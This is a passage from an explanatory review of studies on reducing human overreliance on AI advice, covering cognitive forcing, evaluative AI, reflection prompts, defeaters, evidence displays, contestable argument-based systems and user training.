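| Picked the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient (overreliance) | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people who used them still did much worse than people who had no AI. The designs did not differ significantly. If the people who decided before seeing the AI's answer were typical of the forcing group, many of them must have picked the right ingredient on their own and then switched to a wrong one.

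Forcing also made no significant difference to accuracy over all the meals, possibly because it made people less accurate when the AI was right. In those cases, the published averages show that people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the AI's advice at once, and about 67% with forcing. At those rates, forcing would raise accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth of the time. That threshold is a rough estimate from rounded figures, and the researchers did not test the five-point difference, but the difference fits the general pattern that getting people to reject more wrong advice tends to make them reject more right advice too.

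Participants in this experiment rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.64), but their trust in the AI and their wish to use the system were only slightly lower, and those differences were not significant. Researchers often cite the experiment as evidence that people dislike the designs that help them most. The stronger evidence for this is that people who caught more of the AI's mistakes tended to trust and like the system less. Annoyance at the extra steps could explain this correlation, but so could the mistakes themselves, since someone who notices that an AI has overlooked a plate of rice has a good reason to trust it less.

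Buçinca and colleagues also asked participants how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, and split them into a higher and a lower half. With forcing, the higher half got the whole replacement right on 11% of the AI's mistakes, up from 2%. The lower half's rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. The researchers warn that forcing could therefore widen the gap between people who like to think hard and people who don't.

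The evidence for that warning is mixed. On the simpler measure of picking the right ingredient, the two halves improved almost equally (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). Overreliance fell by about a quarter in both, from 77% to 57% among those who enjoyed thinking and from 50% to 37% among those who enjoyed it less, but only the first drop was statistically significant. Only the people who enjoyed thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less.

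Later evidence on deciding first is also mixed. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites one study that found no significant difference in accuracy between people who decided first and people who saw the AI's advice first. It also cites studies in which radiologists who decided first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. In the hiring experiment on displayed reasoning, every participant decided first, yet those who saw the AI's reasoning agreed with the AI more and used less of the information that only they had. Deciding first gives people an answer to compare with the advice, but they still have to judge which is right.

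The most obvious drawback of forcing is the time it takes. A 30-second wait on each of 60 applications would take half an hour of a loan officer's day. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) describes an experiment by Ma and colleagues that took a similar approach. Their system always gave an explanation, but showed its recommendation only when the recommendation was likely to be right. Participants thought more independently and overrelied less. A system like this has to predict when it will be wrong, and if it could do that well, a bank might instead send those cases to a person.

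### Leaving part of the explanation out

Another form of cognitive forcing gives the user only part of an explanation. In a maze, for example, the system might suggest an exit and highlight the first half of the path to it. The user has to trace the rest to find out whether the exit is right or a wall blocks the way.

De Jong, Paananen, Tag and van Berkel tested partial explanations in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) and found that they can reduce overreliance. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), de Jong adds that the effect in that experiment depended on the difficulty of the task and, as in Buçinca's experiment, on how much people enjoy effortful thinking. Participants did the extra reasoning when they felt able to, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion.

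Partial explanations don't help people who can't complete them, which is a serious limitation because people most need help resisting bad advice when a task is hard. In experiments for a thesis on AI support for high-stakes decisions, Zhang found that people were especially likely to overrely on AI when decisions were challenging. In Vasconcelos's hard mazes, showing the complete path reduced overreliance because it saved people most of the work of checking, and removing half of the path would leave them with more to check. Partial explanations therefore seem best suited to tasks of medium difficulty, where users could work out the missing part but might not bother.

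### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023) proposes in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that the system should usually not recommend anything. He asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgment. Bluster always says what the right decision is, and then why. Prudence never gives an answer, but asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise. When Miller asked an audience of over 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. He argues that current explainable AI is nonetheless built like Bluster.

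Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, draws on research into how experts decide. Experts use intuition to narrow the options to a few likely ones, then look for evidence on each. Good experts look for evidence against each option as well as for it. A recommendation interrupts this process by fixing attention on one option. A doctor who receives a diagnosis with an explanation also has to judge why the AI produced it, whereas receiving evidence instead would let the doctor keep asking what is causing the patient's symptoms.

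Le and colleagues built a version that measures how strongly each finding supports a hypothesis:

weight of evidence = log [P(finding | hypothesis) ÷ P(finding | any other hypothesis)]

The first probability is how often the finding occurs if the hypothesis is true, and the second is how often it occurs if one of the alternatives is true instead. A positive weight counts for the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it.

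In one example, a doctor thinks a patient has Covid, influenza or pneumonia. The three are equally likely at first, the patient fell ill suddenly, and the doctor hears crackling in the lungs. The table uses invented figures for how often each illness produces each finding.

| | Covid | Influenza | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crackling in the lungs | 15% (against) | 15% (against) | 60% (for) |
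| Sudden onset | 30% (against) | 70% (for) | 20% (against) |
| Probability given both findings | 17% | 39% | 44% |

Crackling occurs in 60% of pneumonia patients and 15% of the others, so it multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 4. Sudden onset occurs in 20% of pneumonia patients and an average of 50% of the others, so it multiplies the odds by 0.4. If the two findings are independent within each illness, together they raise the probability of pneumonia from 33% to 44%.

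A system that gives recommendations would display "pneumonia" and list the crackling as evidence. With evaluative AI, the doctor selects pneumonia and sees the crackling listed for it and the sudden onset against it, then selects influenza and sees the reverse. The system does not show the last row of the table. The doctor can see that the case is close, and may order a chest X-ray or a flu test. The doctor can also disregard medically irrelevant evidence. Le and colleagues give the example of dense hair in a skin image, which a model may weigh heavily. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that presents evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

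Experiments on evaluative AI have produced conflicting results. Le and colleagues asked online participants to judge from six features, such as age and location, whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw only that evidence. A third saw the evidence for and against each of the three price ranges, also without a prediction. The third group judged prices more accurately than the other two. It also overrelied less than the group that saw predictions, though it rejected slightly more right answers.

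Participants in the third group relied more on the displayed evidence and less on their own background knowledge. That probably helped people who knew little about house prices. It would be a drawback for a loan officer who knows something the system doesn't, because evaluative AI can only list evidence it has.

Kornowicz's test was less favourable. Participants used 20 personal characteristics to estimate how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income, and could earn up to £6 extra for accuracy. Some worked alone, and others saw the AI's estimate, the evidence for and against, or both. The evaluative group had to click one button to see the evidence in favour and another to see the evidence against. This interface did not significantly improve their decisions. Kornowicz found that they engaged only superficially with the evidence, much as people do with ordinary explanations.

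Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. Le's participants saw the evidence without asking for it, had six features to consider instead of 20, and judged more cases. Kornowicz used only four cases because Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, but four cases give people little chance to learn an unfamiliar display. Still, the result shows that withholding a recommendation doesn't guarantee that people will examine the evidence.

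A person can also turn the evidence back into a recommendation by counting which option has the most in its favour. When all options are equally likely at first, Le's model predicts in essentially this way, by adding up the weights of the evidence. Someone who does the same without questioning any of the evidence is still following the AI's advice, but takes longer to do so.

Doctors may like the design even if it doesn't help them diagnose. *Questions* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which evidence for and against did little to improve physicians' diagnoses. The physicians valued the chance to reflect and were more confident in their final decisions. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is a doubtful benefit, and Cohen's students showed the same pattern after reading ordinary explanations.

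A related design, ExtendAI, asks people to give their reasons for a decision first, then builds its response on those reasons. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested it on investment decisions and found that it fitted into participants' decision-making better than an AI that made recommendations. Such a system may mainly develop what the user already believes, because chatbots tend to raise arguments that favour the user's existing inclination. It would need to look deliberately for what the user's reasons leave out.

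### Questions instead of assertions

An AI can also present its reasoning as a question. The loan officer's system might display the statement "This applicant is high-risk because their income fell below 1,500 in two months" or the question "If an applicant's income falls below 1,500 in two months, does it follow that they are high-risk?" Both versions contain the same fact, but the question prompts the officer to judge whether the conclusion follows, which people often fail to do when they read an AI's reasoning.

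In a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues, which Fischer and colleagues describe, people judged the logical validity of information better when the explanation was phrased as a question. This is encouraging, but people who recognise a bad argument may still accept bad advice.

Fischer and colleagues want to give designers a systematic way to write such questions. They quote someone who works on clinical decision support, who said that explanations of how a system works amount to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it". The same person said that doctors know how to choose a treatment and want more discussion of the output. Their taxonomy combines a list of questions that people ask about AI systems, a classification of educational objectives, and a scheme for Socratic questioning, which exposes assumptions by asking about them. The Socratic scheme divides reasoning into eight parts,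 which the table applies to the loan officer's case.

| Part of the reasoning | A question for the loan officer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What is a refusal meant to protect the bank from? |
| Question at issue | Are you deciding whether this person can repay, or whether their income is regular? |
| Information | Do the bank statements include the latest months? |
| Interpretation | Do two bad months mean that the applicant would miss a repayment? |
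| Concepts | What does "high-risk" mean here? |
| Assumptions | Does the label assume that the applicant has no savings? |
| Consequences | What happens to the applicant if the refusal is a mistake? |
| Point of view | How would the applicant explain these figures? |

The question about savings could expose an omission that the officer would not find by checking the system's arithmetic. But a question this specific requires the designer or the system to have already identified what might be missing. A general question, such as "Has the system overlooked anything?", can be asked in every case but gives the officer little help.

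Fischer and colleagues hypothesize that their questions would reduce overreliance. They cite research on doctors' reasoning in which reflection worked better than other interventions, such as checklists and feedback. The doctors in those studies were correcting their own first impressions, so the questions may work less well on someone who has no impression of their own and is looking at an AI's finished answer.

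### Reflection machines

A reflection machine is a system that displays questions to users while they are making a decision. Haselager and colleagues developed the idea for medicine. When a doctor is about to accept a recommended diagnosis, the machine displays questions about why the diagnostic system might have recommended it, what else could explain the symptoms, or whether something about this patient is unusual. It may also point out an inconsistency in the data. The doctor has to answer before going on, and so has to produce a justification for the choice instead of only approving one.

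Jovchevski and colleagues favor the reflection machine mainly because the doctor takes ownership of the decision. They also answer several objections, including that people might come to trust the machine too much, which would only move the automation bias from one system to another. They reply that the risk is smaller because the machine asks questions and does not assert facts. That is true of an open question such as "What else could this be?" But "Have you considered that this patient smokes?" implies that smoking is a concern, and if the machine never asked about smoking, the doctor might think it unimportant.

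Some proponents of reflection machines accept that the machines are unsuitable when people have only seconds to decide, and that answering the questions can become a routine. A doctor who has to justify every diagnosis may soon have a stock sentence for it. The proponents suggest that the machine should adapt its questions to the doctor's previous answers and make its follow-ups hard to predict, which a language model could do. This might keep doctors attentive, but it would also take up more of their time and could irritate them more.

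Any design that interrupts people risks habituation, which de Jong compares to the way computer users learn to dismiss repeated security warnings without reading them. There are reasons to expect the effect of these designs to wear off, but most experiments have lasted a single session, so they can't show whether it does. Zhang also found that people overrely more after repeated interactions with an AI, so the need for reflection could grow as the prompts become easier to ignore.

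De Jong also raises the opposite possibility, that the prompts might keep working but professionals might come to reflect only when prompted. Experienced staff may also find the questions tedious or insulting, and it is unclear whether they, their employer or the system should decide who has to answer them. An employer that measures staff by the number of cases they complete has little reason to accept the delay, especially if a rival product offers the same advice without it.

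An organisation that asked loan officers to justify their decisions only when they overruled the system would push them towards agreeing with it. Asking them to justify every decision would avoid this, but they would have roughly twice as much to write if they overruled the system half the time, and 20 times as much if they did so in one case in 20.

### Defeaters

Veluwenkamp and Buijsman (2025) propose that systems should display defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a piece of advice, along with their recommendations. One kind, an undercutting defeater, is a reason to think the advice is unreliable, for example that the loan system learned from few applicants with irregular income. The other, a rebutting defeater, is evidence for a different answer, for example that this applicant has enough savings to cover the two bad months.

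Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to countering automation bias. In their medical example, a system recommends a diagnosis of Condition A from a scan, and the interface then shows laboratory results from the patient's record that are more typical of Condition B. A doctor who would not have opened the record now has the contrary evidence on the screen, which addresses weak automation bias. Showing this evidence may do less against strong automation bias, although someone who trusts the system over their own judgment could give more weight to evidence that comes from it.

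Readers tend to miss what displayed reasoning leaves out. Defeaters would also help with this, because the text would then include the missing consideration. Unlike evaluative AI, a system with defeaters still gives a recommendation, so users keep most of the time that the AI saves them.

Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that too many defeaters would overload people, who might then ignore them or click through them as a formality. A display that shows an objection to every recommendation doesn't help users tell right advice from wrong. The researchers leave the right number for each setting to later research, and they support their case for defeaters with argument rather than experiments.

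Such an experiment would have to include both correct and incorrect advice. Suppose the system labels 100 applicants correctly and 10 incorrectly, and a defeater appears for 8 of the incorrect labels and 20 of the correct ones. An officer who reversed the label whenever a defeater appeared would correct 8 errors and introduce 20. The officer would do better to treat the defeater as a reason to look more closely, but would again need the time and knowledge to check. If the defeater itself is mistaken, perhaps because the savings belong to a joint account, the officer can only ignore it. A system built on arguments that people can challenge would let the officer correct it.

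## Interfaces that let people test and dispute the reasoning

An interface can also leave the AI's answer on the screen and make the evidence and reasoning behind it easier to check or change. A loan officer who sees an applicant labeled "high-risk" might open the relevant bank statements beside the label, expand one step of the system's reasoning, or add information about the applicant's savings to see whether the label changes.

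### Evidence in place of explanation

Putting the evidence next to the advice makes the advice easier to check. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online participants assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill may never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI was wrong about half of them. Participants saw its verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened to show the documents it had used. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, with a five-minute limit per claim.

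Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In Kim's experiment, where the sources were on other websites, people opened a link only about a quarter of the time. Explanations made participants less likely to open both documents every time. Without an explanation, 83% did so, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. But the explanations didn't significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict. Across all groups, participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones.

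Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people also have the evidence. The results fit that conclusion, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much overreliance the evidence prevented. Participants could also choose "Do more research" without penalty, and someone who always chose it would have had an overreliance rate of zero. The researchers had first asked people whether each claim was true or false, but changed the question because people in the pilot sessions often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI.

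Evidence can also persuade people for poor reasons. The researchers hid the sources' names, and some participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its format and language. One participant usually sided with the AI if the evidence contained numbers and data "from respectable sources", although nothing on the screen identified a source.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, directly compared evidence with explanations. People judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and individual people were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human vote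 for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested whether the AI could still help people with the sentences it was bad at. Nine groups, averaging about 70 people each, saw different parts of its output, and a tenth group worked without it. For most of these groups, the table shows how accurate individual raters were on the 280 sentences. "Better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference from working without help.

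| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% (better) | Worse |
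| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% (better) | Worse |
| A case for each verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

Seeing the AI's reasoning with its verdict helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, so it did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. Quoted evidence was the only form of help that significantly improved it. Jain and colleagues describe quoted evidence as the only form that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The verdict alone also fits that description if "no harm" means no significant drop in accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw only the verdict did somewhat worse than people without help, while those who saw the evidence did slightly better.

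One probable reason is that the AI can quote accurate, relevant passages and still draw the wrong conclusion from them, while people who see only the passages can draw a better one. Showing only the passages would help less if the AI had picked misleading ones or missed the important one. The most useful display also left out the AI's verdict, which makes it closer to evaluative AI than to Warren's interface.

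The researchers let people who saw the evidence decide the 280 hard sentences by majority vote and let the AI decide the rest. Overall accuracy reached 91.3%, which meant about 70 fewer errors than the AI made alone. Practice may explain part of this gain, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, people's unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made people less accurate on those sentences. A bank that tested a display on new loan officers would therefore need to retest it once they had some experience.

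### Interactive displays of reasoning

Evidence lets a person check the answer, but someone who wants to know how the AI reached it still has to read a long text. In *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a second language model divides the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 into four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it, and giving the final answer. It also writes a short summary of each phase. Users see the summaries first and can click through to the original sentences. One version shows the phases as blocks that fill the screen, and the other shows them on a timeline.

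Eighteen people used both displays (the blocks and the timeline) and the plain text, with a different problem for each. They described the model's strategy somewhat better with the displays, scoring a median of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1 for plain text. They also found the blocks less demanding than the text, and all but one preferred a display. Both displays showed directly how much of the reasoning went on checking, so people's estimates of that share were off by a median of only 0.3 percentage points with either one, compared with 14.6 with plain text. When asked to find the step where the model became confident in its answer, 13 people succeeded with the blocks, 11 with plain text and 8 with the timeline.

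The displays had almost no room to improve people's judgement of whether the AI's answer was correct, because 17 of the 18 participants judged this correctly with plain text. With the timeline 16 did, and with the blocks 17. Felder and colleagues attribute the high scores to easy questions. One asked how many clips a girl sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May, which most people can work out without reading any reasoning. The experiment therefore can't show whether ReTrace helps people catch errors, though it does show that people need less effort to understand how a model approached a problem, which may be a first step towards finding a mistake in a harder one.

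The summaries could also introduce mistakes, since a language model writes them. Users can check them against the original text, but they save little reading if they check every summary.

Conklin and North want to extend this kind of display to whole conversations, where an early assumption may affect many later answers. Their workspace stores each question and answer with whatever reasoning the model provides. The prototype displays them side by side, draws the reasoning as a linked graph, and lets users move between a point in the graph and the sentence it came from. Conklin and North have proposed but not yet built tools for changing the reasoning. These would let a user reject an assumption and start a new branch of the conversation without it, while keeping the old branch for comparison.

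Removing an assumption is harder than deleting a sentence. If the loan officer deletes the statement that the applicant has no savings, a later summary may still repeat it, and the model will read it there. Conklin and North therefore want the workspace to find later passages that depend on the deleted one and mark them for review. They also suggest directing users first to the steps with the highest value of

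priority = uncertainty × consequences

where the consequences depend on how much of the later reasoning relies on that step. A slightly doubtful income figure that supports four conclusions could then come before a very doubtful remark that supports only one. They present this as an idea to test.

Conklin and North have not yet reported any results from users. They plan to compare their workspace with ordinary chat and with chat that displays raw reasoning, using both right and wrong advice and measuring overreliance and underreliance separately. They also plan to compare it with a simpler version that lets people edit the reasoning but has no links between answers. They say that if the full workspace is barely better than this version, that would count against their design, even if users preferred the full workspace.

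### Decisions made of arguments

A more radical design makes the decision depend on reasons that people can change. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a language model write out the arguments for and against a decision and record which of them support or attack one another. Each argument would link to the passage it came from. A separate program, called a solver, would then apply fixed rules to determine which arguments stand and what decision follows.

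In their medical example, the system recommends drug X for a patient. Its arguments include that the patient's symptoms match condition Y and that X treats Y effectively. The physician knows that the patient has a condition that makes X unsafe, and adds this as an argument that attacks the second one. The solver then recomputes the result. Nothing attacks the physician's argument, so the solver accepts it and rejects the argument about effectiveness. Without that support, the recommendation may change to avoiding X and considering an alternative.

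This kind of interface lets people use knowledge that the AI lacks. Participants in the hiring experiment could not tell the AI what they knew, but here the physician only has to state the missing fact and what it counts against.

Whether the recommendation actually flips depends on the solver's rules and on where the physician attaches the objection. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, use a rule that gives every argument a starting score, b, between 0 and 1. The combined strength of its supporters is

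S = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the strengths of the individual supporters. The rule combines the attackers in the same way to get A. The final strength of the argument is then

b + (1 − b) × (S − A) if S is at least as large as A

b − b × (A − S) if A is larger

Suppose "prescribe X" starts at 0.5, the argument about symptoms has a strength of 0.6, and the argument about effectiveness has a strength of 0.5. All scores here are invented. The two arguments' combined support is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which raises the recommendation to 0.9. The physician then adds the contraindication with a strength of 0.9. If it attacks the argument about effectiveness, that argument falls to 0.05, but the recommendation only falls to 0.81. If it attacks the recommendation directly, the recommendation falls to 0.45.

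A system that recommended any drug with a score above 0.5 would change its advice only in the second case. The rule treats the two supporting arguments as separate reasons, although matching symptoms are a reason to prescribe X only if X treats the condition. A physician could therefore raise a valid objection but attach it to a part of the reasoning where it has little effect. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) discusses ways to measure how much each argument or link contributes to a conclusion, which could help people see where an objection would matter.

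The explanation in such a system is faithful in one important respect, because the solver derives the recommendation from the displayed arguments and scores. But the language model's part remains hidden. Users may not know why the model gave an argument a score of 0.6 instead of 0.4, and that difference can decide a close case.

Dejl and colleagues built ArgEval, a system that recommends treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads clinical guidelines and prepares a general set of scored arguments for each treatment, with the conditions under which each argument applies. For each patient, the model extracts the relevant facts and the system drops the arguments that do not apply. Because the scores are set before the patient's case arrives, a hunch in a doctor's note could not change them, although it might affect which facts the model extracts.

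Users can change a score or add an argument, and the change then applies to every later case that meets the argument's conditions. A loan officer would not have to repeat the same objection about savings every week. In a case study, contesting the system's reasoning on a single case substantially improved its performance. But the researchers made the correction themselves, so the result does not show that doctors could find and fix such a mistake. A wrong correction would also apply to later cases, and a bank would have to decide whether one officer could change the reasoning behind everybody's loans.

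Vasileiou's paper is a proposal and reports no experiment with users. Vasileiou and colleagues list four questions that researchers still need to test:

- Does the system save time, or does inspecting and correcting arguments take longer than working without it?
- Do people and the system together make fewer errors, and justify their decisions better, than either does alone?
- How easily can people find and correct mistakes, and do the corrections carry through the rest of the reasoning properly?
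- Does the system reduce or increase mental effort?

An experiment on the second question would need to include mistaken objections. If the physician is wrong about the contraindication, the solver still recomputes and may replace a good recommendation with a bad one. A system that people can easily correct could reduce overreliance and increase underreliance.

### Whether people use the controls

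People do not seem to dispute an AI's reasoning often, even when the interface lets them. In *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 16 regular chatbot users thought through everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food. Eleven had rarely or never read a model's reasoning before the study. Each participant used two interfaces that displayed DeepSeek-R1's reasoning before its answer. One showed the reasoning as plain text that they could edit. The other, Hippo, arranged it as a tree of topics that they could add to, change or delete, and paused to ask questions when their circumstances or preferences mattered.

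With the plain text, only four people typed in their own experiences or opinions. The others deleted some text or changed nothing. One participant said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." With Hippo, everyone answered the questions and added or regenerated something, but they rarely edited the tree unless Hippo had paused with a question. One said they didn't want to change the reasoning because it made sense.

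Asking users more often has drawbacks. An early version of Hippo stopped at every step, but the researchers dropped this because it required too much attention. Even with fewer questions, one participant felt that a model that needed to check with the user so often could not be very good.

Participants felt more in control with Hippo (5.75 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.19 for the plain text) and more confident about their decisions. They were not significantly more cautious about the model's answer. Seven said they were more cautious after working on the reasoning and seven said they were less so, in one case because the participant trusted the answer to reflect their own feedback. Participants were not significantly more willing to use Hippo in future (5.25 compared with 4.00, p = .089), though a study of only 16 people could easily miss a real difference. The dilemmas had no right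 answers, so Pang and colleagues could not measure whether people's changes led to better decisions.

Editable reasoning is beginning to move beyond the laboratory. *Deep Interaction* (2026) describes a version that invited users are trying on SafeWork-R1, a public platform for language models. A trial like this could show how often people edit the reasoning when they have their own work to finish.

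Most of Warren's participants opened the evidence, but few of Pang's wrote anything into the plain text. Opening a document takes one click, while disputing a step requires having something to say about it. Warren's participants also had a reason to look, because they had to decide whether to rely on each verdict. Even so, those who trusted the AI more tended to use the evidence less. The correlation was modest (−0.29), but it suggests that people who overtrust a system may be the least likely to use the tools for checking it.

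Hippo's questions help with this because they do not depend on the user becoming suspicious. But a language model chooses them by looking for uncertain or personal points in the existing reasoning. A similar system at the bank could only ask the loan officer about the applicant's savings if the reasoning mentioned them.

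## Training people and training models

Instead of relying on the interface, employers could train staff before they start using a system, and developers could train the model so that its mistakes are easier to notice. A loan officer's training might include a warning that the system makes mistakes, practice on cases where it fails, or feedback on how often the officer and the system are each right.

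### Warnings

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested warnings on 93 people, mostly psychology students, who acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, participants chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated how well each fitted the job. Each set of ratings contained three planted errors. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. One group read only a description of the dashboard. A second also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should therefore check all the relevant information. A third read that they were responsible for the choice, had a legal duty to verify the ratings and would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

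The warning about errors made people check somewhat more. For the first job, they opened an average of 15.2 detail pages about the applicants, compared with 8.3 in the group without a warning. But they did not choose significantly better applicants. All three groups averaged between 4.1 and 4.5 right choices out of five, which left little room for improvement. For the second job, the only significant increase was in reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot, which showed none of the planted errors. People who had read the warning still rated their own decisions more highly than those who had not. The study does not report separate rates of overreliance and underreliance, because the number of right choices combines both kinds of mistake.

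Telling people that they were responsible made them feel more responsible (3.50 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.64), but they did not check significantly more or choose better. This is some evidence against the idea that people follow wrong advice because the decision seems to belong to the system. But Kupfer and colleagues point out that participants in any experiment may expect the experimenters to judge them, so the other groups may have felt accountable too.

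A general warning can even make people perform worse. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people sorted images, for example into real and AI-generated photographs, first alone and then with simulated AI advice that got worse for part of the session. Those told to stay sceptical and review every piece of advice did worse than those given neutral instructions, and did not report more distrust. Peters and Scharlau relate this to the disclaimers on chatbots, which appear with both right and wrong answers.

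### Practice on the system's mistakes

Practice can show people how a system fails, rather than just telling them that it does. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), 234 online workers judged whether reviews were genuine or fake, with help from an AI that was right on eight out of every ten. Between two rounds of ten reviews, most participants practised on eight more, for which they learned whether the AI was right and saw corrections to the weight it had given particular words.

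Afterwards, these participants followed good advice less often. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer 30% of the time, down from 38%. They were no better at resisting bad advice. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their own 61% of the time, down from 64%. Overall accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. These changes did not differ significantly from those in a comparison group that judged the same eight reviews without feedback, so the practice may not have caused them, but there is no sign that it helped.

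Participants underestimated the AI from the start, guessing that it was right on about six reviews in ten. Showing people an AI's failures makes more sense when they trust it too much. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who had encountered a system's errors later checked it more.

### Feedback on accuracy

The same experiment appears in a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology, *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025). The thesis also includes a study of feedback, first published as *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023). In that study, 249 online workers answered six logic questions with an AI that was right two-thirds of the time, then estimated how many they had got right. About half of them next did four practice questions with feedback on their answers and explanations of their mistakes. Everyone then answered six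 more logic questions.

Feedback seemed to help people estimate their own scores more accurately. Among those who had misjudged their score in the first round, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. The table shows the results for the 50 people in this group who had overrated themselves and the 37 who had underrated themselves.

| | Rejected right advice after a wrong first answer | Accepted wrong advice after a right first answer | Correct final answers |
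|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated themselves, before feedback | 76% | 71% | 46% |
| Overrated themselves, after feedback | 64% | 48% | 51% |
| Underrated themselves, before feedback | 32% | 28% | 73% |
| Underrated themselves, after feedback | 55% | 70% | 55% |

People who had overrated themselves seemed to use the advice better, although their gain in accuracy was not significant. People who had underrated themselves got much worse. He suggests that the feedback may have made them overconfident, or that seeing the AI make a mistake may have made them less willing to rely on it.

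Luck could also produce this pattern. Someone who does unusually well on six questions is likely to underestimate their score, and will probably do worse on the next six whatever happens in between. Someone who does unusually badly is likely to overestimate their score and then improve. The apparent gain in self-knowledge may also be partly luck, because the analysis left out everyone who had estimated their score correctly the first time. Comparing everyone who got feedback with everyone who didn't avoids this problem, and in that comparison feedback had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance in the second round.

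He recommends that training show people the strengths as well as the weaknesses of both themselves and the AI. That seems sensible, since participants in both experiments rejected a lot of good advice. But neither experiment retested participants after the session, so even a clear benefit might not have lasted. Shaw and Nave found that feedback during the work doesn't fully solve the problem either.

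### AI literacy

AI literacy courses usually combine instruction on how AI works with advice on using it. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, required organisations that supply or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy for their work. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage AI literacy. The proposal was part of the negotiations over the 2026 amendments to the Act, so employers must now follow the amended text. Neither the original article nor the Commission's proposal required evidence that trained staff catch more errors.

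Such evidence is scarce. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had no untrained comparison group. Puppart and Aru (2025) included one in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They gave 36 Estonian school students either a short description of ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

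Students who read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right ones, compared with 19.1%, a significant difference. If both differences were real, the text would help students decide correctly more often only if ChatGPT were wrong more than about 71% of the time. Students spent only about four minutes on the text and did not report learning significantly more about ChatGPT's limitations than the other group did. Puppart and Aru also cite an experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance, so brief instruction may sometimes work.

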